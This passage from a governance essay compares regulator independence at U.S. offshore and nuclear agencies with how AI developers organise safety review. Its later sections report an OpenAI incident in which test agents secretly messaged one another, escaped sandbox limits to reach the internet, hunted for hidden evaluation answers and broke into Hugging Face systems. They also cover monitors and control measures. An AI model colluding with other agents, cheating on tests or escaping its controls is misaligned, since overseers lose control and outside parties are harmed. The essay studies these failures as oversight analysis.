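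This argument is strong for revenue but weaker for leasing. The MMS's offshore program both offered tracts to drillers and policed the drilling, so its managers had a direct reason to keep projects moving. There was misconduct on the offshore side too. The Interior Department's inspector general described inspectors in Louisiana who accepted meals and sports tickets from oil companies, and one who inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

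Other weaknesses had little to do with either mission. The MMS had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf. Its rules did not require the pressure test that workers on the Deepwater Horizon misread on the evening of the blowout. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) quotes the presidential commission on the spill, which called "failure of industry management" the "clear root cause". BP's chain of command had already weakened its engineers' position. A regulator with one mission and the same 55 inspectors might have missed many of the same problems.

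Events after the split partly support Carrigan. In 2016 congressional auditors reported that restructuring the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing faults in how it investigated accidents and enforced its rules. The bureau still used investigation procedures that predated the disaster. The NRC had likewise kept many of the AEC's methods. In both cases separation removed a conflict of interest from the organisation chart, but better inspections would also have needed money, people and new rules.

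### Why the Kemeny Commission wanted one administrator

Whether one person or several should lead the nuclear regulator became a subject of debate after a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

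President Jimmy Carter appointed John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to lead the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission, as it is usually called, reported that October and found that the NRC already had most of the relevant warning before the accident. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also shut off emergency cooling water too soon, but an NRC publication filed the event under "valve malfunction" and did not mention what the operators had done.

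In 1978 an NRC inspector began asking about the operators' mistake at Davis-Besse. His efforts produced no action for about five months. One week before the accident at Three Mile Island, he used the agency's open-door policy to raise the matter directly with two commissioners, who thought it serious enough to pursue.

His experience supports both sides of the argument over whether a regulator should have one head or several. He could bypass his superiors and go to any of five commissioners, and two of them listened. But nobody at the top had been responsible for making sure that a warning like his reached the commissioners. The Kemeny Commission found that they had isolated themselves from both licensing and management. They decided only about a quarter of licensing cases, and the Kemeny Commission called even that figure misleadingly high.

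The isolation left gaps lower in the agency. When the NRC licensed a plant that still had unresolved safety questions, the division for operating reactors could refuse to take it over from the division that had managed its licensing. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island was still in this "limbo" 13 months after receiving its licence. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time panel of outside experts, recommended more study of possible accidents there. NRC staff labelled the matter "generic", meaning it affected several plants, which allowed them to license the reactor without resolving it.

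The Kemeny Commission (formally the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island) faulted the NRC's organisation and management. It proposed replacing the five-member body with a new independent agency within the executive branch, run by a single administrator from outside the NRC. The administrator would serve a substantial term that did not coincide with the president's, but the president could remove them at any time. A major part of the job would be ensuring that staff in the agency's different offices communicated with one another. The proposal also called for housing the agency's main staff in the same building or group of buildings.

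The administrator would not have had a free hand, however. The same plan included several checks:

- **An oversight committee** of up to 15 people, with its own staff, would report at least once a year to the president and Congress on the agency and the industry.
- **The expert committee on reactor safeguards** would get more staff. It could choose which licence applications to review, take part in hearings and require a formal reply to its objections.
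- **An appeal board** would make the final decision on disputed licences, with no further appeal to the administrator.
- **A hearing counsel** would stay out of the usual private negotiations with applicants, raise safety issues at hearings and appeal against licensing decisions.

The plan would have consolidated management while keeping licensing disputes and expert criticism partly outside the administrator's control. Someone who quotes only the first recommendation could mistake the plan for a general endorsement of a single executive.

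### The case for five, and the compromise of 1980

Carter rejected the idea of a single administrator. GAO, which was finishing its own review, thought one would be best at setting goals, measuring performance and settling issues on time, all of which the NRC had done badly. But nuclear policy might then change abruptly with each new administrator, whereas five commissioners with staggered five-year terms would change it more gradually, after hearing several points of view.

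GAO therefore distinguished policymaking from licensing, inspection and enforcement. It called a commission "clearly superior" for policymaking, which requires deliberation, but considered one person better suited to the other tasks, which require firm, timely decisions. GAO considered splitting the NRC in two, with a commission to write the rules and an administrator to apply them. It left the choice to Congress, but advised that the chairman needed more power if the commission stayed.

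A 1976 law requires agencies with several heads to hold many of their meetings in public, while a single administrator can deliberate in private. An NRC analysis suggested that companies might find one administrator easier to deal with, though the rules against private contact during a licensing case might still isolate an administrator who made the final decision. Easier access would worry anyone who feared that the industry already had too much influence.

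GAO's argument for deliberation assumes that the commissioners deliberate, but in the 1970s they had left much of the policymaking to their staff. They also decide by majority vote, so two commissioners who recognise a danger can be outvoted by three who don't.

*Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* divided authority at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission between the full commission and its chairman. The five commissioners kept control of policy, rules and final decisions in licensing cases. The chairman became the principal executive, who proposes the budget, organises the staff and appoints most of its members. The chairman must follow the commission's general policies and keep the other commissioners informed. In an emergency at a particular plant, the commission's powers pass to the chairman. During the Three Mile Island accident, the five commissioners had discussed evacuation as a group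 with poor information about the reactor.

Congress worried that the chairman would have too much to do or too much control. Carter (1980) amended the plan that May to make the chairman delegate hiring and daily administration to an executive director, who would report to the chairman. The compromise therefore gives each of three levels some power over the staff.

Gregory Jaczko's time as chairman tested it three decades later. In 2011 the NRC's inspector general found that he had acted within his authority but had not been forthcoming with some colleagues about a budget decision that would end the review of a proposed nuclear waste site. The other four commissioners, two from each party, complained to the White House about how he treated colleagues and staff. Jaczko denied wrongdoing and pointed to disagreements over safety after Fukushima.

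In February 2012 the chairman cast the only vote against licensing two reactors in Georgia, because the licence did not bind the owner to make all the safety changes arising from the Fukushima accident. He could control much of what his colleagues learned, but he could not use his executive powers to impose a stricter safety policy on them. Whether this limit was useful or dangerous depends on whether he was right about the licence. The reactors' safe operation so far does not show whether he was, because accidents of the kind he feared are rare.

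### Presidential control of the NRC in 2025 and 2026

The NRC still has five members, and under its current rules the chairman is still the principal executive officer. But the president's power over all five members changed in 2025 and 2026.

In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major regulatory actions to a White House office before adopting them. In May he signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order also limited the expert committee on reactor safeguards to the work required by law and directed it to concentrate on novel issues. The Kemeny Commission had also wanted to free the committee from reviewing every application, but it wanted to give the members more staff and rights.

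The following month Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, without giving a cause. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said his removal was illegal.

A year later, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court made such removals much harder to challenge. It ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, that the president may dismiss that agency's commissioners at will. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) interprets the decision as covering the NRC too. It adds that a president can now enforce White House review of an agency's rules by removing an official who refuses to submit them. The Court reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to voters.

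The ruling weakens the main argument for five commissioners, which is that they prevent the abrupt changes of policy GAO expected from a single administrator. Their terms end one at a time, on 30 June each year. A president who took office in January facing a full commission of opponents, and had to wait for terms to end, would get the first vacancy after 5 months, the second after 17 and the third after 29, which would give the new appointees a majority. Resignations could shorten the wait. With removal at will, a president can dismiss all five on the first day and change policy abruptly, limited mainly by how quickly the Senate confirms replacements.

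The Court has granted only part of what the Kemeny Commission wanted. The Commission's plan let the president remove the head of the agency, but it also called for a single manager, an outside oversight committee and a stronger expert panel. The present arrangement keeps the slow five-member body, makes its members removable and gives the expert panel less to do. A commissioner who expects to lose the job over an unwelcome vote is in much the same position as a tester whom the program head appraises.

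No one has yet measured how this affects the NRC's safety reviews. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, report critics' prediction that the ruling could be used to target the NRC. The figures available so far are about speed. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety evaluation of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, in 18 months instead of the 27 originally planned. The staff may have cut wasted effort, or they may have asked fewer questions. To find out which, an analyst would have to compare their questions to TerraPower with those to earlier applicants, and see whether the answers changed the design.

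### Reactor approvals at the Department of Energy

Another order from May 2025 let some companies avoid NRC licensing for test reactors. It directed the Department of Energy to start a pilot program for reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of having at least three running by 4 July 2026. The department chose 11 projects that August. Companies still need an NRC licence to sell electricity commercially, but Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Energy Department or the military has tested.

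This partly reverses the 1974 split. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's development work, and it now both promotes these reactors and decides whether they are safe enough to run. The comparison with the AEC is limited because the department has authorised its own reactors for decades and employs many people who understand them, and because test reactors are usually much smaller than commercial plants. A small reactor that fails at a remote site can harm far fewer people. Test reactors may also produce data that an NRC reviewer could never get from drawings.

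In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had also rewritten its internal safety and security orders for the pilot program without public notice and had shared them with the companies. The new versions were hundreds of pages shorter and removed at least one safety role. The shorter rules may be better, but the department decided which requirements to drop while also wanting reactors running by a fixed date.

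Whether the reactors start on time will show how fast the department can approve them, but a year or two without an accident at a few small reactors would be weak evidence that it reviewed them well. The NRC's faster route allows a better test of those reviews. The NRC could choose some of the designs by lottery, give them a full review and count the serious problems the department missed, much as engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat. The order is meant to avoid duplicate reviews, so the NRC would have to duplicate a few deliberately.

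### The offshore bureaus merge again

On 3 April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would combine the offshore leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* notes that revenue collection will stay in its own office. The merger therefore undoes only the part of the 2010 reform that separated offshore leasing from safety enforcement.

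The Interior Department expects the merger to reduce duplication and improve decisions over the life of an offshore project, and it promises "no regulatory rollbacks", according to Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*. The president of the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, reasonably argued that two agencies applying the same law can be inconsistent and slow. *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (Schuler, 2026) notes that in 2023 the department moved safety oversight of offshore wind from the leasing bureau to the safety bureau to clarify their roles.

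The two bureaus were never fully independent of each other's mission. Both reported to the same assistant secretary, who could settle disputes between them, and the department as a whole wanted to sell leases. Under the merger, the director of the new agency can settle disputes one level lower. A safety official who objects to a drilling plan may get a faster answer, but fewer people outside the agency will know about the objection.

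The new director will also have a lot of leasing to do, because a 2025 law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and 6 in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming years. Lease sales have public dates, while the benefits of inspections are harder to count, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives some reason to expect the director to spend more time on lease sales and less on inspections.

Senior Democrats asked for an investigation in July because they thought the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Interior completed the merger within days (Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). At the end of August the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton, the oilfield services company that had cemented the Deepwater Horizon's well (Patteson (2026), in *Trump’s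 head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). His move shows that an official's next employer can matter to independence as much as the current one, a problem that splitting or merging bureaus does not address. The move is not evidence that any inspection suffered.

Interior's promise of stronger oversight and its critics' warnings are both still predictions. Major blowouts are too rare to test them within a few years, but inspectors record the violations they find and the penalties that follow. An analyst could compare violations per inspection before and after July 2026 at platforms of similar age and type. A fall might mean that platforms became safer or that inspectors became less demanding, so a team from outside the agency would also need to reinspect some of the same platforms.

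## How AI developers place their safety teams

OpenAI's safety teams test the models that its researchers build, and since July 2026 those teams have reported to a vice president whose job also covers research. In the same month, experimental OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software and data. The causes of the attack go back to May, before the reorganisation, so it is better evidence about the old arrangement than about the new one. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that the reorganisation moved the power to release a model, which belonged to the chief executive.

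### Who tests, secures and releases OpenAI's models

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve AI companies that had published a safety framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In these documents, developers explain how they will look for catastrophic risks in their models and what they will do about them. OpenAI has two: the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), which contains the company's own rules, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and European law.

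OpenAI's staff measure what a new model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and write a capabilities report. A separate report describes the planned safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to release the model. "OpenAI Leadership" (the chief executive or someone he designates) then approves or rejects the recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

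This is close to the satellite agency's single-executive structure, plus a standing panel of advisers who read the main safety evidence but cannot order a stop.

OpenAI's information security program protects its models. Staff need approval from several people to access the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and outside auditors check the controls. The chief information security officer, the advisory group, and the heads of safety systems and preparedness can propose changes to the governance framework. OpenAI does not state in the framework whom the chief information security officer reports to.

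The framework also does not name anyone who checks the content of training data, though the security program protects that data from theft. The omission matters because OpenAI trains its newest models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The tasks and the programs that score them therefore also need vetting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden evaluation files, became more common during one training run, and that training then reinforced it. That run contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Somebody presumably reviewed the tasks beforehand, but an outsider cannot tell who it was or whether that person could have delayed the run.

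The last internal check is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has overseen major model releases since OpenAI announced it in May 2024, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can review executives' decisions and demand reports from them, and the board can reverse those decisions. When Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's new corporate structure in October 2025, she announced that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's risk thresholds.

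The committee's directors have real authority to stop a release, and the research division neither appoints nor pays them. But the committee gets most of its information from the executives it oversees. Its role in changing the rules is also less clear than its role in releases. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for updating the governance framework and presents important changes to the committee "for oversight", but that phrase does not make clear whether the committee can reject them.

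### What other developers put in writing

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 percent means the framework did not mention a practice, and 100 percent means it met the highest possible standard. The median company scored 18 percent overall. The table gives the results on independent review for five companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded.

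| Written commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A risk committee of managers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| A risk committee of the board | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| An oversight body besides the board | 0% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit of AI risks | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
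| All governance criteria together | 35% | 49% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

Of the two leading companies, OpenAI had documented a strong board committee but no risk officer, and Anthropic had documented a risk officer but no strong board committee. None of the five companies had much in place for internal audit, the best protected position in the Three Lines Model.

The other three disclosed less about who decides. Google DeepMind referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Meta mentioned a specific leadership team and promised to consult outside experts where relevant. xAI's only claim about security was that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and it described no structured way to report risks to senior management. Stelling and colleagues do not identify anyone at these companies, or at Anthropic, who vets the content of training data.

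The scores rate written commitments, so a company with careful reviewers and a short document will score badly, and one that ignores its well-written commitments will score well. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing. The scores also measure only whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came second to Anthropic on governance. The researchers disclose this, but having a reviewer who advised on the work under review is a familiar problem.

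The documents also date from 2025. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI published its governance framework three months later.

California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. That should make companies keep their commitments, but it may also encourage them to make weaker ones, because a violation is harder to prove when a company has written "may consider" instead of "will." Many of the frameworks already used such language for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

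### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. His teams worked on making models behave as intended and tested them for dangerous capabilities. On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that he was leaving and that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had sent staff a memo about a new structure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) sets out the change:

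- **Before:** the safety teams worked under Heidecke, while Mia Glaese was a vice president of research and head of alignment.
- **After:** the safety teams work under Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems. Jain reports to Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety.

Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint. Accounts of the memo are less clear about whom Heidecke had reported to. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader, so the old reporting line may have been less independent than the word "merger" suggests.

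Chen argued that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. These are good reasons for safety staff to work closely with researchers, but not for a research executive to write the safety staff's appraisals.

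Critics point out that a safety reviewer may have to slow the faster cadence Chen described, and that the executive responsible for research is now in charge of the reviewers. The newsletter argues that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left, though that number was growing. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February, and the team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, resigned in July, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics.

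Departures are ambiguous evidence. People leave because nobody listens to them, but they also leave for better jobs, and OpenAI was losing senior commercial staff at the same time. The newsletter is right to put more weight on the chart.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain the danger. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. Dent (2026) relays the same account in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

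OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, which was first published without a request to OpenAI for comment. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

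The two sides disagree more about what to call the arrangement than about the arrangement itself, since neither disputes that different people lead the work on different dangers. The practical question is who considers dangers that span subjects, such as a model using its skill at cyberattacks to escape from a test. If Jain does, OpenAI still has one person who considers the risks as a whole, though she also runs other safety teams. If nobody does, OpenAI has repeated a fault of the shuttle program, where no one in management was responsible for the total risk.

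In the terms used for the satellite agency, dispersing a specialist office is the opposite of consolidating it. OpenAI seems to have moved its safety staff closer to the research leadership while dividing some of them by subject. If so, it made, at about the same time, the two changes most likely to weaken a reviewer's position. But the subject leaders may well know more about their fields than a general team did, and a shared manager could combine their findings. A published list of who signs each capabilities report would settle much of this.

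Engadget noted that in July the company still had the head of preparedness it had hired earlier in the year. The May framework lets whoever holds that post propose changes to the rules. The spokesperson's statement did not mention the post.

### The Hugging Face attack

The attack began with tests of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. The company ran many copies of its models, known as agents, in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another, but they could use an internal service called Artifactory to install software. OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

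- **12 May:** during a training run, an agent left the first message for other agents on Artifactory.
- **26 May:** an agent used the service to reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- **5 July:** after heavy agent activity had crashed the service, OpenAI's security team opened an incident. It blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed.
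- **8 July:** agents regained access to the internet and rebuilt their message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face, partly through flaws that its own engineers did not know about. They gained control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity. The next day, the company connected it to the attack.

No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them were looking for answers to their test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

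Wired reported the reorganisation on 10 July, a day before the break-in. By then agents had been exchanging messages for about two months, and an internal team had known about some of this for at least five weeks. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They treated the incident as a service crash and repaired it, when they might have stopped the model that was evading its controls.

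The failure was therefore in how a warning was passed on, and it happened under the old structure, which gives some support to Chen's complaint about coordination. However, OpenAI's account does not identify the team that saw the messages, and that team's place in the organization matters. Closer integration might have helped if researchers saw the messages and safety staff never heard about them. If safety staff saw them but could not get the attention of the people running the tests, they needed more authority. An internal audit function like the one Schuett proposed would have been responsible for checking whether such warnings reached the people who could act.

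OpenAI had also chosen to concentrate its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted it had not monitored the model that escaped. The six days between the end of the attack and the first alert fell after the reorganisation, but a change of superiors a week earlier could hardly have altered the monitoring system.

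### Who decides that a model is dangerous

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for any model it classifies as "High" capability. For a model it classifies as "Critical", it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

After the attack, Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the model responsible had already reached Critical under "a plain reading" of the framework, because it had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. A lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The company did not answer Fortune's specific questions.

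The top cyber tier in the May 2026 framework, Critical, covers a model that can attack "hardened targets" from start to finish given only a general goal. The agents attacked Hugging Face from start to finish without even that instruction, but whether it counted as a hardened target is a matter of judgement. In August OpenAI announced that a different model, Astra, might have reached Critical, and said this was separate from the attack.

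The company that must add the safeguards also makes the classification. NASA's managers had similar control when they did not declare Starliner's thruster failures a mishap, and so did Boeing when it presented MCAS as part of an older system. In such cases, nobody needs to overrule a safety reviewer, because the rule that would lead to a dispute never applies.

OpenAI is also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has good reason to, because the existing rules covered too little of what models might do inside the company. But OpenAI has just failed to contain a model, so it has an interest in how the next version defines failure. It would help if the board's committee published its own view of the new text.

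### What the merged line has stopped

OpenAI stopped a good deal of work after the merger, which suggests that the merger had not disabled review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and a significant number of Astra's workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security requirements. Glaese spoke publicly for the new requirements, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

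One of the new rules resembles what the Columbia investigators wanted, because staff no longer have to prove danger before stopping work. Automated monitors now examine training and evaluation runs in which capable models use tools. When a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But OpenAI does not explain who may restart the work, or what happens if the research team wants to continue and the safety team does not.

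In the clearest case, OpenAI wanted to run smaller training runs and evaluations before letting the large training run proceed, so that it could study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models would act as intended. OpenAI also reports that its stricter security standards had made its research much slower and more expensive. The research division therefore gave up time and money for safety while the safety teams reported to one of the division's executives.

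OpenAI's decision to hold back training counts against the strong claim that reviewers under a research executive cannot prevail, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary times. OpenAI's models had attacked another company about five weeks before the announcement, and carrying on at full speed would have been commercially and technically reckless. A program head can more easily ignore a reviewer when the defect is ambiguous and nobody outside is watching. It is also unclear from the announcement who made the decision, or whether safety staff had asked for it. And because the company held back training rather than a finished model, the case does not test whether reviewers could stop a release that the chief executive wanted.

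Public decisions also don't show how testers worded their findings. The tester with the sticking valve weakened the review in his draft, before anyone had to overrule him. To see whether the merger has had that effect at OpenAI, someone would need to compare what testers first wrote with what the advisory group received, before and after July. It would be simpler to count how often the group advised against a release and how often leadership rejected its advice. The numbers might be too small for firm conclusions, but they would be better evidence than a list of resignations.

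### Robinson's essay and the dismissed researchers

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch. He resigned in 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. As Mint quotes him, the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes too little care. He wrote that its approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

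Robinson had seen the evidence for release after release, so his opinion deserves more weight than most outsiders'. But in the passages that Mint quotes, he blames confidence and haste and does not mention the July merger. He wants AI companies to use more of the safety expertise from other fields, and new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. Neither proposal concerns reporting lines. His view is closer to Vaughan's account of Challenger than to the case against a single executive. If he is right, moving the safety teams back out of research would not be enough.

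OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. It also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and the pauses it announced in August support this claim.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. According to Mint, the stated reason was that they had violated policies on sensitive information. A company may have to dismiss people who mishandle valuable secrets, including safety researchers. The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone in another department for the same conduct. Either way, colleagues who are unsure whether a warning would count as a leak may now write less down. A safety office could reduce that risk by telling its staff in advance exactly whom they may inform, including outside the company.

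### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

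No court has ruled on California's claims against OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the figure of 80 incidents is OpenAI's own count and that not all of them were cyberattacks. A company that looks harder for incidents will also find more of them. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

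The two sides contradict each other on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control, which bears on internal review. The state asserts that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. In OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company then informed Hugging Face. Internal emails should resolve this if the case goes to trial. They may also show who received the warning in late May, which would be more useful for judging the old reporting lines than anything OpenAI has published.

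The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI had not answered the state's detailed questions about other incidents. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter far more. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board committee is supposed to oversee releases, is also a defendant.

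### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Of the twelve companies' frameworks, only Anthropic's created a dedicated executive post for this work. Under its May 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant decisions to train or release models and made sure the policy had enough resources. The table compares the post with OpenAI's advisory group.

| | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) |
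|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Company leaders from several departments | A senior member of the company |
| Access | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | The same kinds of report, and anonymous reports from staff about breaches of the policy |
| Stop authority | None; it advises leadership | Approves decisions alongside the chief executive |
| Who else hears | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

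On paper, the officer has more power than an adviser, because the company needs the officer's approval and the officer can refuse it. Stelling and colleagues could not tell, however, whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. If the chief executive and the officer must both agree, either can stop a dangerous model, but if the chief executive can settle a disagreement alone, the officer can only advise.

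Anthropic's staff could report breaches anonymously, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation and to give them a way to raise concerns about the officer's own conduct with the board. It also promised not to use contracts to stop employees from publicly criticising its safety practices. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, received the same reports as the board before a release. But the trust had only a consultative role, while OpenAI's board committee has clearer power to halt a model.

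The weak point is how the post is filled. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He knew the models as well as anyone and was senior enough to argue with the chief executive. But he was also one of the people most responsible for making the models more capable, so his role combined research and safety much as Glaese's new job does at OpenAI. Anthropic's critics could fairly ask why its arrangement attracted so much less attention than OpenAI's.

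An officer with Kaplan's standing may refuse a release that a junior tester would never dare to question, but may also seldom want to refuse one. To find out which is the case, an outsider would need to know how often the officer has withheld approval and whether the chief executive went ahead with the release anyway.

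## Outside assessors and proposals for a single government AI project

An outsider could learn how often Anthropic's officer has withheld approval only from records that AI developers have rarely shown anyone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give assessors "employee-like access".

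Suppose the space agency invites a valve engineer from a university to spend six weeks with the satellite program. The university will employ her even if the launch is late, so she has less reason than the tester to blame the rig. She can also tell people outside the agency what she found. But the program head decides whether to invite her, which rigs she may use and whom she may question, and can launch regardless of her findings. Of the six components of independence, such an assessor usually has two: separate pay and a second audience for the findings. The company being assessed keeps stop authority and control over access, and often has a say in who the assessors are and how disputes end.

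Outsiders used to test most AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers appear when a company uses a model internally, and others depend more on the company's monitoring than on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Defenders of consolidation also complain about reviewers who join late and know too little. Apollo proposes bringing outsiders in earlier, without making them report to the developer. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from this change, but its point about timing is sound.

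### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026, the day California sued the company. Apollo and METR evaluate AI models for dangerous behaviour. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire studies the computations inside models. The table draws on these organisations' announcements and on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article that quotes OpenAI's descriptions at length. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

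| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it examines** | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | What happens inside models during training |
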